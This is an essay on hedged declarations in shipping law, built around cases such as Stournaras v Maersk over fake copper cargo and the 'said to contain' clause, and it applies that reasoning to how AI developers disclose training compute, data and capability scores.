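# "Said to Contain": Hedged Declarations in Shipping and in AI Developers' Claims about Compute, Data and Capability

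## How "said to contain" works, and what AI developers declare

A bill of lading is the receipt a carrier gives for goods it has agreed to transport. Buyers and banks rely on it when they pay, often while the goods are still at sea and neither has seen them. Carriers write "said to contain" on the receipt when somebody else packed and sealed the container. The phrase means, roughly, that the sender supplied the description and the carrier has not looked inside.

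AI developers publish figures for the computing used to train a model, descriptions of its training data, and scores for what it can do. Most readers can check very little of this. Whether these statements should carry the carrier's phrase, or something like it, depends on why the phrase protects a carrier. Courts and legislatures have worked on that question for more than a century and still do not quite agree.

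### A container of tuna

In November 2012 a Maersk ship left Cartagena, in Spain, with a container of frozen bluefin tuna bound for Japan. The buyer, the Japanese company Kyokuyo, said the fish arrived damaged, and the dispute reached the English High Court as *Kyokuyo v Maersk Line* (2017). The agreed facts were that the container held 206 loose tuna loins and some bags of smaller parts (460 bags, by the buyer's count). The shipper sends the goods and, in this trade, usually packs them. The carrier (here Maersk) transports the sealed container, and the consignee (here Kyokuyo) receives it.

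Maersk made two statements about this container on its receipt. Under a heading for particulars furnished by the shipper, it wrote "1 Container Said to Contain 206 PCS FROZEN BLUEFIN TUNA LOINS". In another box, headed as the carrier's own receipt, it wrote "1 container". Maersk could vouch for the container, since anyone on the quay could count it, but it was only passing on the shipper's figure of 206 loins.

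The entry was also incomplete. An earlier draft had listed 666 pieces, loins and bags together, with a total weight. The final receipt left out the bags but kept the weight of 18,740 kg, so 206 loins appeared to weigh as much as all 666 pieces. The carrier could have noticed this by comparing the two documents, without opening the container. "Said to contain" plainly covers a carrier's failure to look inside a container, but much less clearly covers a failure to compare its own papers. That problem becomes serious when the carrier already holds the container's verified gross mass, the weighed or calculated mass required before loading since July 2016.

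The tuna travelled under a sea waybill, which is similar to a bill of lading but non-negotiable. The two companies chose it to avoid further delay. Maersk's draft bill of lading had the same layout and the same phrase. In an ordinary sale, the bill has a larger role than the waybill had here, because the seller uses it to get paid. The seller packs the container, hands it to the carrier in exchange for a bill, and presents the bill to the buyer or the buyer's bank for payment. Both sides in the High Court's *Stournaras Stylianos Monoprosopi EPE v Maersk A/S* (2024), a case about containers of supposed copper, accepted that payment against bills of lading is commonplace in international trade. The buyer or bank therefore relies on a description that the carrier, who never saw the goods, copied from the seller, who has every reason to describe them favourably.

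According to *‘Particulars furnished by shipper’*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, carriers move a quarter of a billion containers a year and typically receive them already packed and sealed, so inspection is often limited to the outside.

### What the Hague Rules require

The Hague Rules, a 1924 international convention, set the basic terms for bills of lading. A 1968 protocol amended them to form the Hague-Visby Rules. Three provisions of Article III are relevant to the carrier's phrase "said to contain".

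Under rule 3, a shipper can demand a bill that shows the marks that identify the goods; the number of packages or pieces, the quantity, or the weight, as the shipper has given it in writing; and the apparent order and condition of the goods. Because the second item uses "or", the bill has to show only one of those measures. The carrier can also leave out any mark, number, quantity or weight that it reasonably suspects is inaccurate or had no reasonable means of checking.

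Rule 4 makes the bill prima facie evidence that the carrier received the goods as described, so a court will take the description as true unless the carrier proves otherwise. Under the 1968 amendments, the carrier may not bring contrary proof once the bill has passed to a third party acting in good faith. A carrier that states an unqualified number may therefore have to pay for goods that were never in the container.

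Under Rule 5, the shipper guarantees to the carrier that the marks, number, quantity and weight it furnished are accurate, and must indemnify the carrier for losses caused by errors in them. Together, the rules let the buyer rely on the carrier, and the carrier on the shipper. This works well enough if the shipper is solvent and can be found.

The exception in rule 3 permits a carrier to leave a number out. In practice, carriers print the shipper's number and disclaim it in the same line, which the exception does not mention. They do this because sellers want a document that shows a quantity, which the buyer's bank wants to see, and a carrier that left it blank would lose business. Maersk's standard form, as the High Court set it out, gives the shipper's particulars "without responsibility of or representation by Carrier" and has the shipper warrant on the back that they are correct.

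### When the words have no effect

American statutes deal with the hedge directly. Under the federal provision, the U.S. Code's *Liability for nonreceipt, misdescription, and improper loading* (49 USC 80113), a common carrier is liable if the goods do not match the bill. Subsection (b) lifts that liability if the carrier meets all three of its conditions.

1. The shipper loaded the goods.
2. The bill either describes the goods by marks or labels, or by a statement of their kind, quantity or condition, or carries words such as "said to contain", "shipper's weight, load, and count" or "contents or condition of contents of packages unknown".
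3. The carrier does not know whether it received the goods or whether they fit the description. The protection reaches only as far as this ignorance.

The phrase appears only in the second condition, as one of two options. Writing "said to contain" doesn't protect a carrier that packed the container itself or one that knows the truth. Subsection (d) removes the effect of such words in two more situations. If the carrier loads the goods, it must count the packages, and "shipper's weight, load, and count" has no effect except for goods concealed in packages. If the shipper loads bulk freight, provides adequate scales and asks the carrier in writing to weigh it, the carrier must determine the quantity, and "shipper's weight" has no effect.

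The Uniform Commercial Code, the model commercial law that American states enact, has much the same rule in fewer words. New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Liability for Nonreceipt or Misdescription* (2014), lets a buyer who paid in good faith relying on the description recover from the carrier, except to the extent that the bill indicates that the carrier does not know what it received, "if that indication is true". Congress's 1916 statute on bills of lading likewise protected such statements "if true", and the drafters who recodified it in 1994 replaced those two words with the statute's present structure.

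The most useful idea in this body of law seems to be that "I do not know what is in the box" is a statement of fact about the speaker, and so can be a lie. A carrier that has looked inside and then writes "said to contain" has made a false declaration, even if the shipper's description is correct.

The Rotterdam Rules, the most recent attempt at a worldwide rule, treat hedges differently. The United Nations (2008) adopted this carriage convention in the hope of replacing the Hague family. Under Article 40, a carrier that receives goods in a closed container may disclaim responsibility for their description and number if it has not inspected them and does not otherwise have actual knowledge of the contents. The test for weight is stricter. The carrier may disclaim it only if nobody on its side weighed the container and it had not agreed with the shipper to do so, or if there was no practicable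 or commercially reasonable way of checking the weight.

Article 40 also makes the hedge compulsory in some cases. A carrier that knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that a material statement is false or misleading must add a disclaimer of responsibility. Carriers that know nothing can add the same sort of disclaimer, so a bank reading one cannot tell whether the carrier suspects fraud or is simply ignorant. In this respect the American rule is clearer, although Article 40 seems stricter, because the American proviso allows a declaration of ignorance only from carriers that really are ignorant. The problem does not yet affect most shipments, since the University of Oslo's treaty collection lists the convention as not in force.

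### Courts that disagree

Under the Hague Rules, judges have decided what effect the hedge has, and judges in Canada reached opposite answers over one small loss of steel. In 1974 the ship *Ermua* carried steel angles, a type of long bar, from Antwerp to Montreal in 19 strapped bundles called "lifts". One lift never arrived, and three others arrived still strapped but four pieces short each. The bill gave the number of pieces in every lift, but under a rubber stamp that read "contents unchecked but said to contain indicated number of pieces".

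In *Coutinho, Caro & Co. (Canada) Ltd. v. Owners of the Vessel Ermua* (1979), the Federal Court trial judge made the carrier pay for the 12 missing pieces. A claims manager had testified that counting every piece would be impractical and would drive freight rates too high. The judge thought counting the bars in a bundle was time-consuming but not difficult, and held that a carrier cannot escape responsibility by stamping a clause on the bill. He conceded that the shipper may well have packed the bundles short, but put the burden of proving it on the carrier.

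Two years later, the Federal Court of Appeal ruled for the carrier in *The Owners of the Vessel Ermua v. Coutinho, Caro & Co* (1981). The three judges relied on the word "or" in rule 3, which required the carrier to show a number of packages, *or* a quantity, *or* a weight. The carrier had satisfied the rule by showing 19 lifts without qualification, and rule 4 gave evidential value only to that statement. The carrier did not have to state the number of pieces per lift, and nothing in the Rules stopped it from adding that number with a qualification that made it meaningless. The buyer therefore had to prove that the 12 pieces had been on board, and could not.

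An earlier appeal from Ceylon fits this reasoning. In *The Attorney General v. The Scindia Steam Navigation Co. Ltd*, the bills of lading for 100,652 bags of rice stated that weight, contents and value were unknown. The ship delivered 235 bags too few. Because the clause did not cover the number of bags, the court treated that number as strong prima facie evidence of how many the ship had loaded.

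But judges elsewhere have refused to let carriers state a weight and then disclaim it. The Canadian trial judge cited an American decision of the 1950s about sheepskins, in which the court held that a carrier with doubts about a weight should leave it off the bill. The carrier could not print the weight and then disclaim it with a stamp, because such stamps make bills less useful for financing trade. He also cited three French decisions that reached similar conclusions. The Canadian appeal judges probably have the stronger argument on the text of the Rules, but the American court better explains why people want bills of lading. Its answer, that a declarer who cannot stand behind a number is free to leave it out, also has some appeal outside shipping.

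A German court drew a finer distinction, between naming the source of a figure and declaring that one could not verify it. UK P&I Club's *Jurisprudence on Interpretation of the Hague-Visby Rules*, a digest from a shipowners' insurer, summarises the Hamburg Court of Appeal's ruling of 9 November 2000 on a cargo of wheat shipped from Tianjin to Rotterdam. The bill was stamped "said to weigh", and less wheat was unloaded than the bill showed. The judges held that the stamp did not help the carrier, because under the Rules the weight on a bill always comes from the shipper, so "said to weigh" told readers nothing new. To escape liability, the carrier had to state that it had had no reasonable means of checking the weight.

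Commentators disagree on whether the leading English case, the *River Gurara*, treats those two things as different. The ship broke up off Portugal in 1989, with the loss of lives and all its cargo. Many of its containers travelled under bills of lading that listed bales, bags or cartons as "stc", or "said to contain". The CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime case summaries, reports that the Court of Appeal held that the phrase meant the same as "contents unknown", so the cargo owners had to prove by other evidence what was on board. *When Is A Package Not A Package* (1998), by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, gives nearly the opposite account. It reports that only "weight, number and quantity unknown" removes the bill's value as evidence, while "said to contain" has "a much lesser effect" and indicates that the shipowner accepts the shipper's details.

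The database's reading is probably right about proof. The Federal Court of Australia, in a 2004 appeal over a container of posters, quoted the *River Gurara* judges at length. Colman, the trial judge in *River Gurara*, had said of the bills in that case that the shipper's count is not prima facie evidence if the carrier's wording distances it from the count. The Australian court also cited Lord Justice Phillips's lead judgment in the Court of Appeal as one of its authorities for the view that clear disclaimers of knowledge have this effect. Norton Rose's advice that a carrier should write "unknown" if that is what it means holds either way.

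A hedged number can be worthless as proof of what was shipped and still help set the limit on what a carrier owes for lost goods. Under the Hague-Visby Rules, that limit is the greater of 666.67 units of account (an International Monetary Fund currency measure, worth about £1.10 each in 2017) per package or unit and 2 units of account per kilogram. For the tuna container, treating the box as one package gives a limit of about £41,000, based on its weight, while treating each of the 206 loins as a unit gives about £151,000. The judge held that each loin counted as a unit. The Federal Court of Australia likewise rejected the argument that a disclaimer cancels the number for this purpose. It cited Lord Justice Diplock's explanation to the diplomats who voted on the 1968 text. He told them that if the bill shows a container "said to contain" 20 packages, the reader sees the figure 20 and knows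 the limit, but if it shows only "general merchandise", the container is the package.

### Five ways to qualify a statement

The Hamburg and *River Gurara* disputes are both about whether two sorts of hedge are the same. It helps to separate five.

*Attribution* names the source of a claim, as in "X says". A developer who writes "our supplier states that this dataset contains only licensed text" asserts only that the supplier said so, not that the text is licensed. That assertion is still false if the supplier never said it. The CML CMI Database also summarises a dispute over household goods sent from London to Kampala, in which the carrier had entered "Container said to contain 3 LOTS" on the bill. The carrier could not show that the shipper had said this, and the court held the carrier responsible for the misdescription.

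*Ignorance* means declaring plainly that something is unknown. An AI developer might write, "We do not know whether the test questions appeared in the training data." This is honest if the developer does not know, and deserves more credit if the developer tried to find out.

An *estimate* gives a figure with a margin. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported in 2024 that it had used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity to build a model, and put the resulting carbon emissions at 2 to 300 tonnes. Each range is a claim that the true value lies within it, so either could be wrong. The top of the carbon range is 150 times the bottom, which makes the range unlikely to be wrong but also hard to use.

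*Scope* limits what a statement covers, as in "This figure is for the final training run, excluding earlier experiments." Within those limits, the statement is unhedged. The danger is that people will repeat the figure without the exclusion.

*Vague* wording commits the developer to the least. "Training data may include publicly available web pages" is true whether the developer used the whole web or none of it. Diplock's "general merchandise" is the shipping equivalent, and that vague description left the shipper with the lower cap on compensation.

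Hedging by attribution or ignorance is honest only when the declarer has no firsthand knowledge of the contents. A declarer who packed the box can still honestly give an estimate or limit the scope of the declaration, since a person may know a thing only approximately or choose to report only part of it. The carrier's "said to contain" depends on not having firsthand knowledge, which is the first reason to be wary of applying it to AI developers.

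### What developers declare, and how little

AI developers make declarations about training compute, training data and capability. *Training compute* is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Training data* is the text, images and other material the model learned from. *Capability* is what the finished model can do, which developers usually report as a test score.

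*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best survey of how much AI developers disclose. It scored 13 companies on whether they adequately disclosed each of 100 pieces of information, such as the amount of hardware used in training or the main sources of licensed data. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each.

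Some of the fall may come from changes in the scoring rather than in what companies disclosed. The 2025 edition revised the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and the researchers had to collect the information for six companies themselves. Still, scores fell for most of the companies included in both years, by 29 points for Meta and 37 for Mistral, and some companies withdrew information they had previously given. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed training compute of 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024, along with its energy and carbon ranges. In 2025 it disclosed none of the three, although it was among the top scorers overall.

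Training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies were most opaque. Companies tend to publish capability evaluations of their flagship models, but Wan and colleagues found that they often gave too little detail for an outsider to reproduce the results, and that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Without that disclosure, a reader cannot tell whether a model solved the problems or had already seen the answers.

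The Index awards points for disclosing information, so a high score is not evidence that the information is correct. Most of what readers might want to know is missing, and they have to take most of the rest on trust.

### Who cannot check?

People call both a shipper's tally and a developer's compute figure "unverifiable", which can mean that the reader has no way to check the claim or that the declarer has no way to check it either. Both are true when a carrier takes a sealed container, but the law protects the carrier only because the carrier itself can't check the contents. If the reader's inability to check were enough, every carrier would always be protected, since an overseas buyer can never see into the container.

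A developer describing its own training run is in a different position because it chose the data, rented or owned the chips, and ran the process. In the language of the shipping cases, it is the packer, and under the first condition of the American statute, "said to contain" does not protect a party that loaded the goods. AI21 could still find out its compute figure after it stopped publishing it. The exception in the Hague Rules lets a carrier stay silent about information it suspects is inaccurate or cannot check, but most of the silence that the Index records concerns information the companies know or could look up.

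This argument has limits, because packing something guarantees access to it but not knowledge of it. Developers also use datasets that others assembled, which puts them closer to the carrier's position. Even when a developer gathered the data itself, it may hold far more text than its staff could ever read. The dispute over counting steel bars then arises on a much larger scale, about when "merely time-consuming" becomes "no reasonable means of checking". A developer can also train a model from beginning to end and still have no list of its capabilities, because the only way to discover them is to test the model.

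Each case therefore raises three questions: who did the packing, what the declarer knew or could easily have checked, and what the reader took the words to mean. The first question and most of the second come from the American statutes, and the exception in rule 3 adds the part about reasonable means of checking. The third comes from the disagreement between the Hamburg judges and the Canadian appeal judges, which was mainly over what a stamp means to a reader with money at stake.

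AI21's 2024 disclosure is an easy case to test them on, because AI21 trained the model itself. It presumably had records of which chips ran and for how long, which is enough to work out the compute. Electricity and carbon depend on factors that a developer may have to estimate, and AI21 gave ranges for those. A reader would take 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP as a figure that the company had worked out and was prepared to defend. If AI21 had written that its model was "said to have used" that much compute, the sentence would have sounded more careful but been less honest, because it would have suggested that somebody else did the training.

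## Containers said to hold copper that held concrete

In November 2019 Maersk issued bills of lading for containers of copper scrap that stated more than twice the weight recorded in its own computer system. The buyer paid against two of the bills and received concrete. In the tuna case, Maersk could also have found an error by comparing two of its own documents, but that made little difference. In *Stournaras v Maersk* (2024), the High Court had to decide how far a disclaimer protects a carrier when the same sort of comparison would have exposed a fraud.

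### Two weights for the same containers

Stournaras, a Greek scrap-metal trading company, agreed three contracts with a Dubai company, Alembery General Trd Fzc, to buy copper scrap at prices from US$3,200 to US$4,700 a tonne. It paid US$279,261 in advance and owed the balance when Alembery presented the shipping documents, including the bills of lading. According to papers from a later lawsuit in Dubai, the sellers had agreed with Mr Stournaras to load the goods only under his personal supervision. They sent him photographs of the goods and of loaded trucks, and on 27 November they kept him at his hotel.

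Alembery packed and sealed the containers and handed them to Maersk at Jebel Ali, Dubai's port, for shipment to Piraeus. This report uses a count of 14 containers, which appears in both the judge's account of the shipping instructions and his table of weights. The judgment's opening paragraph gives the number as 22, and several law firms repeat that figure.

| Bill of lading | Containers | Shipper's declared weight (kg) | Weight measured at the port (kg) | Measured as a share of declared |
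|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 52,110 | 16,200 | 31% |
| Second | 4 | 100,210 | 44,000 | 44% |
| Third | 8 | 198,560 | 82,900 | 42% |
| Total | 14 | 350,880 | 143,100 | 41% |

The measured weights include the steel containers themselves, so the cargo alone fell even further short.

DP World, which runs the terminal at Jebel Ali, weighed the containers and gave Maersk the results between 17 and 21 November. On 26 November Maersk issued the first two bills with the shipper's weights on them. Alembery presented the bills to Stournaras the same day, and Stournaras paid US$459,031.

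Stournaras's head accountant had tried and failed that day to get into Maersk's customer website. She got in the next morning, after the company had paid. One tab showed the bills with the declared weights, and another showed the weights from the port. She noticed the difference and raised it with Maersk almost immediately, but Maersk took no action. Alembery never presented the third bill, so Stournaras never paid the balance on the third contract.

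When the cargo reached Piraeus, Stournaras had the six containers under the first two bills weighed in front of surveyors and customs officers. DP World's weights were right, and the containers held cement blocks. Customs would not give Stournaras access to the other eight because it did not have the original bill. Stournaras won a judgment against Alembery in Dubai, but Alembery had disappeared, so Maersk was the only party worth suing.

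### Why Maersk had a second weight

The second weight was each container's verified gross mass. Planners need it to decide where to put the container on a ship, and a wrong figure can bring down a stack or send containers overboard. IMO's *Verification of the gross mass of a packed container*, a guidance page from the United Nations shipping agency, explains that misdeclared weights had contributed to accidents at sea. The agency's safety committee responded in 2014 by amending the main treaty on safety at sea.

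Under the amended rule, the shipper must verify the gross mass of each packed container in one of two ways. It can weigh the packed container on calibrated equipment. Or it can weigh everything that goes inside, including pallets and packing material, and add the weight of the empty container, using a method that the authorities in the country of packing have approved. If the shipper has not supplied a verified weight, the ship's representative and the terminal may obtain it on the shipper's behalf.

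Maersk's weight figure came from DP World, which weighed the containers and had no stake in the sale. This mattered because a shipper that lies about weight on a bill of lading can repeat the lie in its own verification, and the two false figures will then agree.

Maersk's customer service staff prepared the bills by copying the weights from the shipper's instructions. They understood that they had to use the declared weights and could not change them. DP World's weights arrived electronically in the same booking system but appeared on a different screen, where the staff who planned the stowage got them. Maersk removed a container from the load list if it had no verified weight by the deadline, but nobody compared the verified weights with those on the bills.

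### Why the three claims failed

Stournaras first argued that Maersk had breached the Hague Rules, which its bills incorporated, by misstating the "apparent order and condition" of the goods. It said that containers weighing less than half their declared weight were plainly not in good order, and that a reasonable check would have included comparing the two weights.

The earliest case cited to the court, from 1875, concerned a cargo of feathers in bags, and none of the cases involved containers. In all of them, the courts read the phrase as referring to what a carrier can see from the outside. Lionel Persey KC, sitting as a judge of the High Court, held that nobody can see a container's weight from the outside.

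But the judge did not think a carrier could ignore everything else. If its staff see a container fall and hear glass shatter, or a refrigerated container of fish smells of rot, the carrier must either note the problem on the bill (making it "claused" rather than "clean") or refuse to issue one. He also agreed that a carrier should draw attention to the discrepancy if it knows that a container declared at 10,000 kg weighs only 2,000 kg. The claim failed because Maersk's staff did not know about the discrepancy and because Stournaras had not shown that a reasonable carrier in 2019 would have compared the weights, although the judge accepted that Maersk could have done so.

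Maersk also relied on its printed disclaimer, and Stournaras answered with a remark by Mr Justice Phillips in *The Sirina* (1988). Phillips had said that the gap between the cargo loaded and the cargo declared must at some point become so great that any ship's master would know the bill was wrong. If the master says nothing, even a bill marked "weight unknown" may imply that the quantity loaded was not "wildly at odds" with the stated figure.

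Persey saw much merit in this remark, although it had not been necessary to the decision in *The Sirina*. But the remark depends on one person knowing both what came aboard and what is written in the bill. On a traditional cargo ship that person was the master. In container shipping, as the judge noted, systems on shore have largely taken over the master's role, and at Maersk the knowledge was split between two groups of office staff. The discrepancy was obvious to anyone who looked at both screens, as Stournaras's accountant showed, but the court found that nobody at Maersk had reason to compare them.

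The second claim was for negligent misstatement. Stournaras accepted that Maersk had made no statement of its own about the actual weight, but argued that the bills implied that Maersk knew of no reasonable grounds to suspect the shipper's figures. Persey firmly rejected this. He held that the bills could not imply any such statement about the figures they included, because the Hague Rules let a carrier leave out figures it doubts. He also thought Stournaras was assuming that Maersk had the knowledge it was supposed to be disclaiming. Stournaras had also alleged deceit but withdrew the allegation after the evidence, and the judge said the allegation should never have been made.

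The reasoning on misstatement is probably the weakest part of the judgment. Maersk's disclaimer covered the containers' weight and contents, but the statement Stournaras wanted the court to imply was about what Maersk knew. A carrier can decline to vouch for a weight and still lead a reader to assume it has no proof that the weight is false. American statutes address this by protecting the carrier's hedge only if its ignorance is genuine. Persey reached a similar result a few paragraphs later, but by creating a duty to take care rather than by reading anything into the words on the bill.

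Stournaras's third claim was that a carrier with notice of a fraud owes a duty of care not to let the fraudster use the bill. Stournaras admitted that no court had recognised such a duty. English judges deciding whether to create one ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties had a close enough relationship, and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Carriers already owe consignees a duty of care over their own misstatements, and Stournaras said the new duty was a small step from there. The weighing rule had put carriers in an unusually good position to stop this kind of fraud, and a carrier could satisfy the duty just by writing a note on the bill.

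Maersk's objections were mostly practical. It asked how large a shortfall would amount to notice of fraud, and whether the answer would differ for copper and cheaper goods. It said that carriers are not in the business of detecting fraud, and that a buyer can send a surveyor to watch the packing. Maersk also argued that the Hague Rules already settle how much care a carrier must take over the particulars on a bill, and that a consignee who wants more assurance should bargain for it in the contract of sale.

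### Paragraph 81

Persey agreed with Stournaras on the principle. He wrote in paragraph 81 that a named consignee has "a strong case" if it can prove that the carrier knew or ought to have known of a substantial discrepancy between the declared and verified weights when it issued the bill. The carrier should then have claused the bill or not issued one. He reasoned that such a discrepancy would lead the carrier to assume that somebody was using the bill as an instrument of fraud, and that it would be fair to impose a duty to prevent that. But he dismissed the claim in paragraph 82 because there was no evidence that Maersk had any reason in 2019 to suspect the shippers or to check their weights.

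The duty he described is fairly narrow. It protects the consignee named on a "straight" (non-negotiable) bill. Stournaras did not argue for a duty to anyone else, so a bank or later buyer that took a negotiable bill would need to persuade another court to extend it. The judge also did not say how large a "substantial" discrepancy has to be. Gard's *English High Court rejects consignee’s claim against the carrier* (2025), a commentary by a shipping insurer, asks whether courts should measure it in tonnes or as a percentage, and whether the value of the cargo matters. These questions will matter much more when a container is 10% too light than when it is 60% too light.

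Since Maersk won on the facts, a later judge could ignore paragraph 81. Lawyers disagree about how much it changes. Penningtons Manches Cooper thinks the judge created a new duty, and that simply writing "particulars furnished by shipper" may no longer be acceptable. Robinson and Mazibuko, writing for a South African law firm, emphasise that he refused to impose a general duty to detect fraud. The transport insurer TT Club, in *The importance of express exclusions and disclaimers in bills*, presents the case as a lesson in the value of disclaimers. A Maersk spokesperson said in Global Trade Review's *UK fraud ruling on non-existent copper cargoes ‘could have implications’* that the judgment creates no new duties for the company.

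The most specific prediction comes from Stournaras's solicitors, Watson Farley & Williams. Their *Duty of care on carriers* (2024) suggests that the result would probably have been different if the person issuing the bills had had both weights in front of them. The losing side's lawyers have an interest in reading the judgment this way, but they seem to be right, since the judge said much the same about a carrier that knows of a discrepancy. No appeal appears to have followed, and no court appears to have applied paragraph 81 since.

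Stournaras also lost on Maersk's counterclaim. Under Maersk's printed terms, the "Merchant" includes the consignee and must cover the carrier's losses if the shipper's particulars are wrong. Stournaras, which had already paid for the nonexistent copper, therefore owed Maersk AED 35,541.66 for unpaid invoices, €5,420 for holding on to the containers, and €8,409.60 for destroying the concrete.

### The check that Maersk added

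Maersk began to compare the two weights within months of these shipments, for reasons unconnected with Stournaras. In January 2020 a stack of containers collapsed on another of its ships, the *Aotea Maersk*, and the company found that a container on board was much heavier than its declared weight. Maersk (2020) then told customers that a container would fail its new check in any of three circumstances:

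- the verified weight differed from the weight in the shipping instructions by 5,000 kg in either direction;
- the verified weight was more than the container could lawfully hold;
- the verified weight was less than that of the empty container.

A failure would cost the customer US$100 per bill of lading. In practice, customer service staff checked a spreadsheet of declared and verified weights every day. All 14 of Alembery's containers would have failed the first test easily, because the smallest gap between the two weights was 12,560 kg. The court heard that the new procedure had since uncovered several cases of fraud.

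Maersk (2024) later reduced the trigger to 3,000 kg and raised the charge to US$300 per container. It announced these changes a few weeks before the judgment, so it was not reacting to paragraph 81. Other carriers have introduced similar charges. Wackett, a shipping journalist, reported that the Japanese carrier ONE would penalise gaps of more than three tons per standard 20-foot container.

The charge does almost nothing to deter fraud. Alembery would have paid US$300 for its three bills at the 2020 rate, and it collected more than US$459,000 on two of them. The comparison itself matters because it shows an employee both weights before the fraud is complete, or at least before the ship arrives.

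In its latest notice, Maersk (2026) kept the 3,000 kg trigger for most containers, set 5,000 kg for tanks, and introduced an early warning so that customers whose figures do not match can correct them before the deadline. This helps honest shippers who have made a mistake, but it also alerts a fraudster to the mismatch. The fraudster can then add more concrete or lower the weight on the bill. A lower weight would at least reveal the shortfall to a buyer who is paying by the tonne, but none of these notices provides for warning the buyer directly.

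### Cement blocks in place of videocassette holders

American judges had dealt with a very similar fraud in the 1990s. Daewoo's American company ordered 1,240,800 plastic videocassette holders from Hang Fung, a manufacturer in Hong Kong, and in 1996 received 14 containers of cement blocks. By then Hang Fung had collected its money from the bank by presenting the shipping documents, and had disappeared. The carriers' bills of lading gave each container's weight as 17,500 kg and were marked "Shipper's Load and Count" and "S.T.C.". The containers actually weighed between about 6,700 and 9,500 kg, according to the trial judge's opinion in *Daewoo Intern. (America) Corp. v. Sea-Land Orient* (Bissell, 1998).

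Daewoo argued that the carriers should have used the public scales in Hong Kong, and that they would then have noticed that the containers were too light and had to open them. Roth (1999), in *Daewoo International (America) Corp. v. Sea-Land Orient Ltd*, answered for the appeal court that a carrier has no duty to break the seals on a container unless it has notice that something is wrong. Daewoo was in a better position to prevent the loss, because it could have sent a representative to watch the loading or told the bank to withhold payment until somebody had inspected the goods.

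American courts are harder on carriers about weight than Persey was. A bill of lading does not count as evidence of what is inside a sealed container, because the carrier cannot see in. But a carrier can usually weigh a container easily, so the weight on a bill counts as evidence against the carrier, even if it has added "said to weigh" or "shipper's load and count". Bissell cited an earlier case in which padlocked and sealed containers of Brazilian coffee arrived about 20 tons short. The carrier had to pay despite the three disclaimers on its bill.

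The rule did not help Daewoo, because none of its goods had gone missing in transit. Hang Fung had loaded cement blocks from the start, and proof that 17,500 kg of something went aboard would not show that it was plastic. Bissell also noted that Daewoo had given no evidence of what the videocassette holders should have weighed, and found it hard to believe that they would have been heavier than bricks. As Roth pointed out, Hang Fung could have weighed the cement blocks and declared their true weight, leaving no discrepancy to notice.

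Stournaras had much better evidence in this respect. It was buying metal by the tonne, so containers at 41% of their declared weight meant it was being cheated even if they held only copper. Maersk also had the true weights, whereas Daewoo's carriers had never weighed the containers and had nothing to compare. Roth's rule applies only where the carrier has no notice of a problem. *Daewoo* does not settle whether an unread figure in the carrier's own booking system would count as notice, and *Stournaras* settles it only for one carrier in 2019.

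### Does this reward a company for not looking?

The two cases suggest that, in general, a qualifier such as "said to contain" protects a declarer on matters it could not see, and protects it less as contrary evidence reaches its own files. Daewoo's carriers had no contrary evidence and were fully protected. Maersk had such evidence but had not noticed it, and was protected only because the court found that it had no reason to look. A carrier whose clerk sees both weights and issues a clean bill anyway would probably be liable, whatever its printed terms.

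One objection is that this rewards a company for not comparing its records. Maersk avoided liability because the people who wrote the bills and the people who planned the stowage used different screens, and a company can organise its screens however it likes. A more careful competitor with software to compare the figures would have known about the discrepancy and might have owed Stournaras the money. Stournaras told the court that Maersk's system created an extreme risk of giving effect to fraud, even though any employee could easily have found the data that exposed it.

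Persey based his answer on the words "ought to have known". A carrier cannot rely on its ignorance if a reasonable carrier would have looked. But Stournaras had to prove that a reasonable carrier would have done so in 2019, and Persey found no evidence of that. The weighing rule was a safety measure, Maersk used the weights for that purpose, and its witnesses said they had no reason to expect the two figures to be grossly different.

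This seems right as a principle, since a large company holds far more information than it could cross-check. The finding about 2019 is harder to accept. Governments had made weighing compulsory because declared weights were unreliable. Peat (2007), in *Weight misdeclaration issue in the spotlight again*, reported that Maersk in South Africa was introducing fines of US$1,000 per container when the actual weight of the contents differed from the shipping instructions by more than 1,000 kg. It was finding about 20 weight problems a day, down from between 80 and 100. According to India Shipping News' *Maersk levy heavy charges for mis-declaring goods inside containers*, the company had also charged a fee for misdeclared cargo since August 2019, three months before Alembery's shipments.

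None of this shows that Maersk expected fraud rather than carelessness. Its sales director in South Africa told Peat that he did not think the errors were deliberate. But this kind of fraud was publicly known. Roanoke's *Fraudulent Copper Shipments from China* (2015), an insurance notice, warned about containers of supposed copper scrap that held bricks, and said that these were not isolated incidents. Stournaras had to prove what carriers knew, and the judge had to decide on the evidence the parties brought. More evidence about the industry might have changed the outcome.

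Judging each carrier by what other carriers do also creates a problem. If they all keep the two weights apart, none of them is careless by the standards of the trade, and the first to compare them takes on a legal risk that the others avoid. Maersk started comparing them anyway because it had its own reasons to worry about collapsing stacks. Now that Maersk and at least one competitor charge for discrepancies, the excuse that worked for a 2019 shipment would be much harder to use. Robinson and Mazibuko expect that, after 2020, courts will be more willing to find that carriers ought to have known. They also advise buyers to check the verified weight on the carrier's website before paying, which would have saved Stournaras US$459,031.

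An AI developer can divide its knowledge in the same way. Suppose its engineers log which chips ran and for how long, while its communications team publishes a training compute figure taken from an early plan and labels it "approximate, based on internal estimates". Compute calculated from the logs would be twice as high, but nobody compares the two. The developer might say, as Maersk did, that the people who issued the document had no reason to doubt the number. That excuse would be much weaker than Maersk's, because Maersk was repeating another company's figure and had collected the port's weights for a different purpose. The developer produced both figures, and a reader would naturally assume that the published one came from the logs. "Approximate" could honestly cover a few per cent of uncertainty in converting chip-hours into FLOP, but it would not excuse a twofold error that one message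 to the engineers would have caught.

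## Rusty pipes under a clean bill

Maersk escaped liability for the supposed copper because nobody there had compared its two weights. In *The Saga Explorer* (2012), another English High Court case, the carrier could not claim ignorance. A surveyor had written 16 pages of remarks on the condition of the cargo, much of it rusty, before the carrier's agent signed bills of lading describing it as in apparent good order. The carrier relied on a clause in its printed form under which "apparent good order and condition" did not mean free of rust.

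### From the survey to the payment

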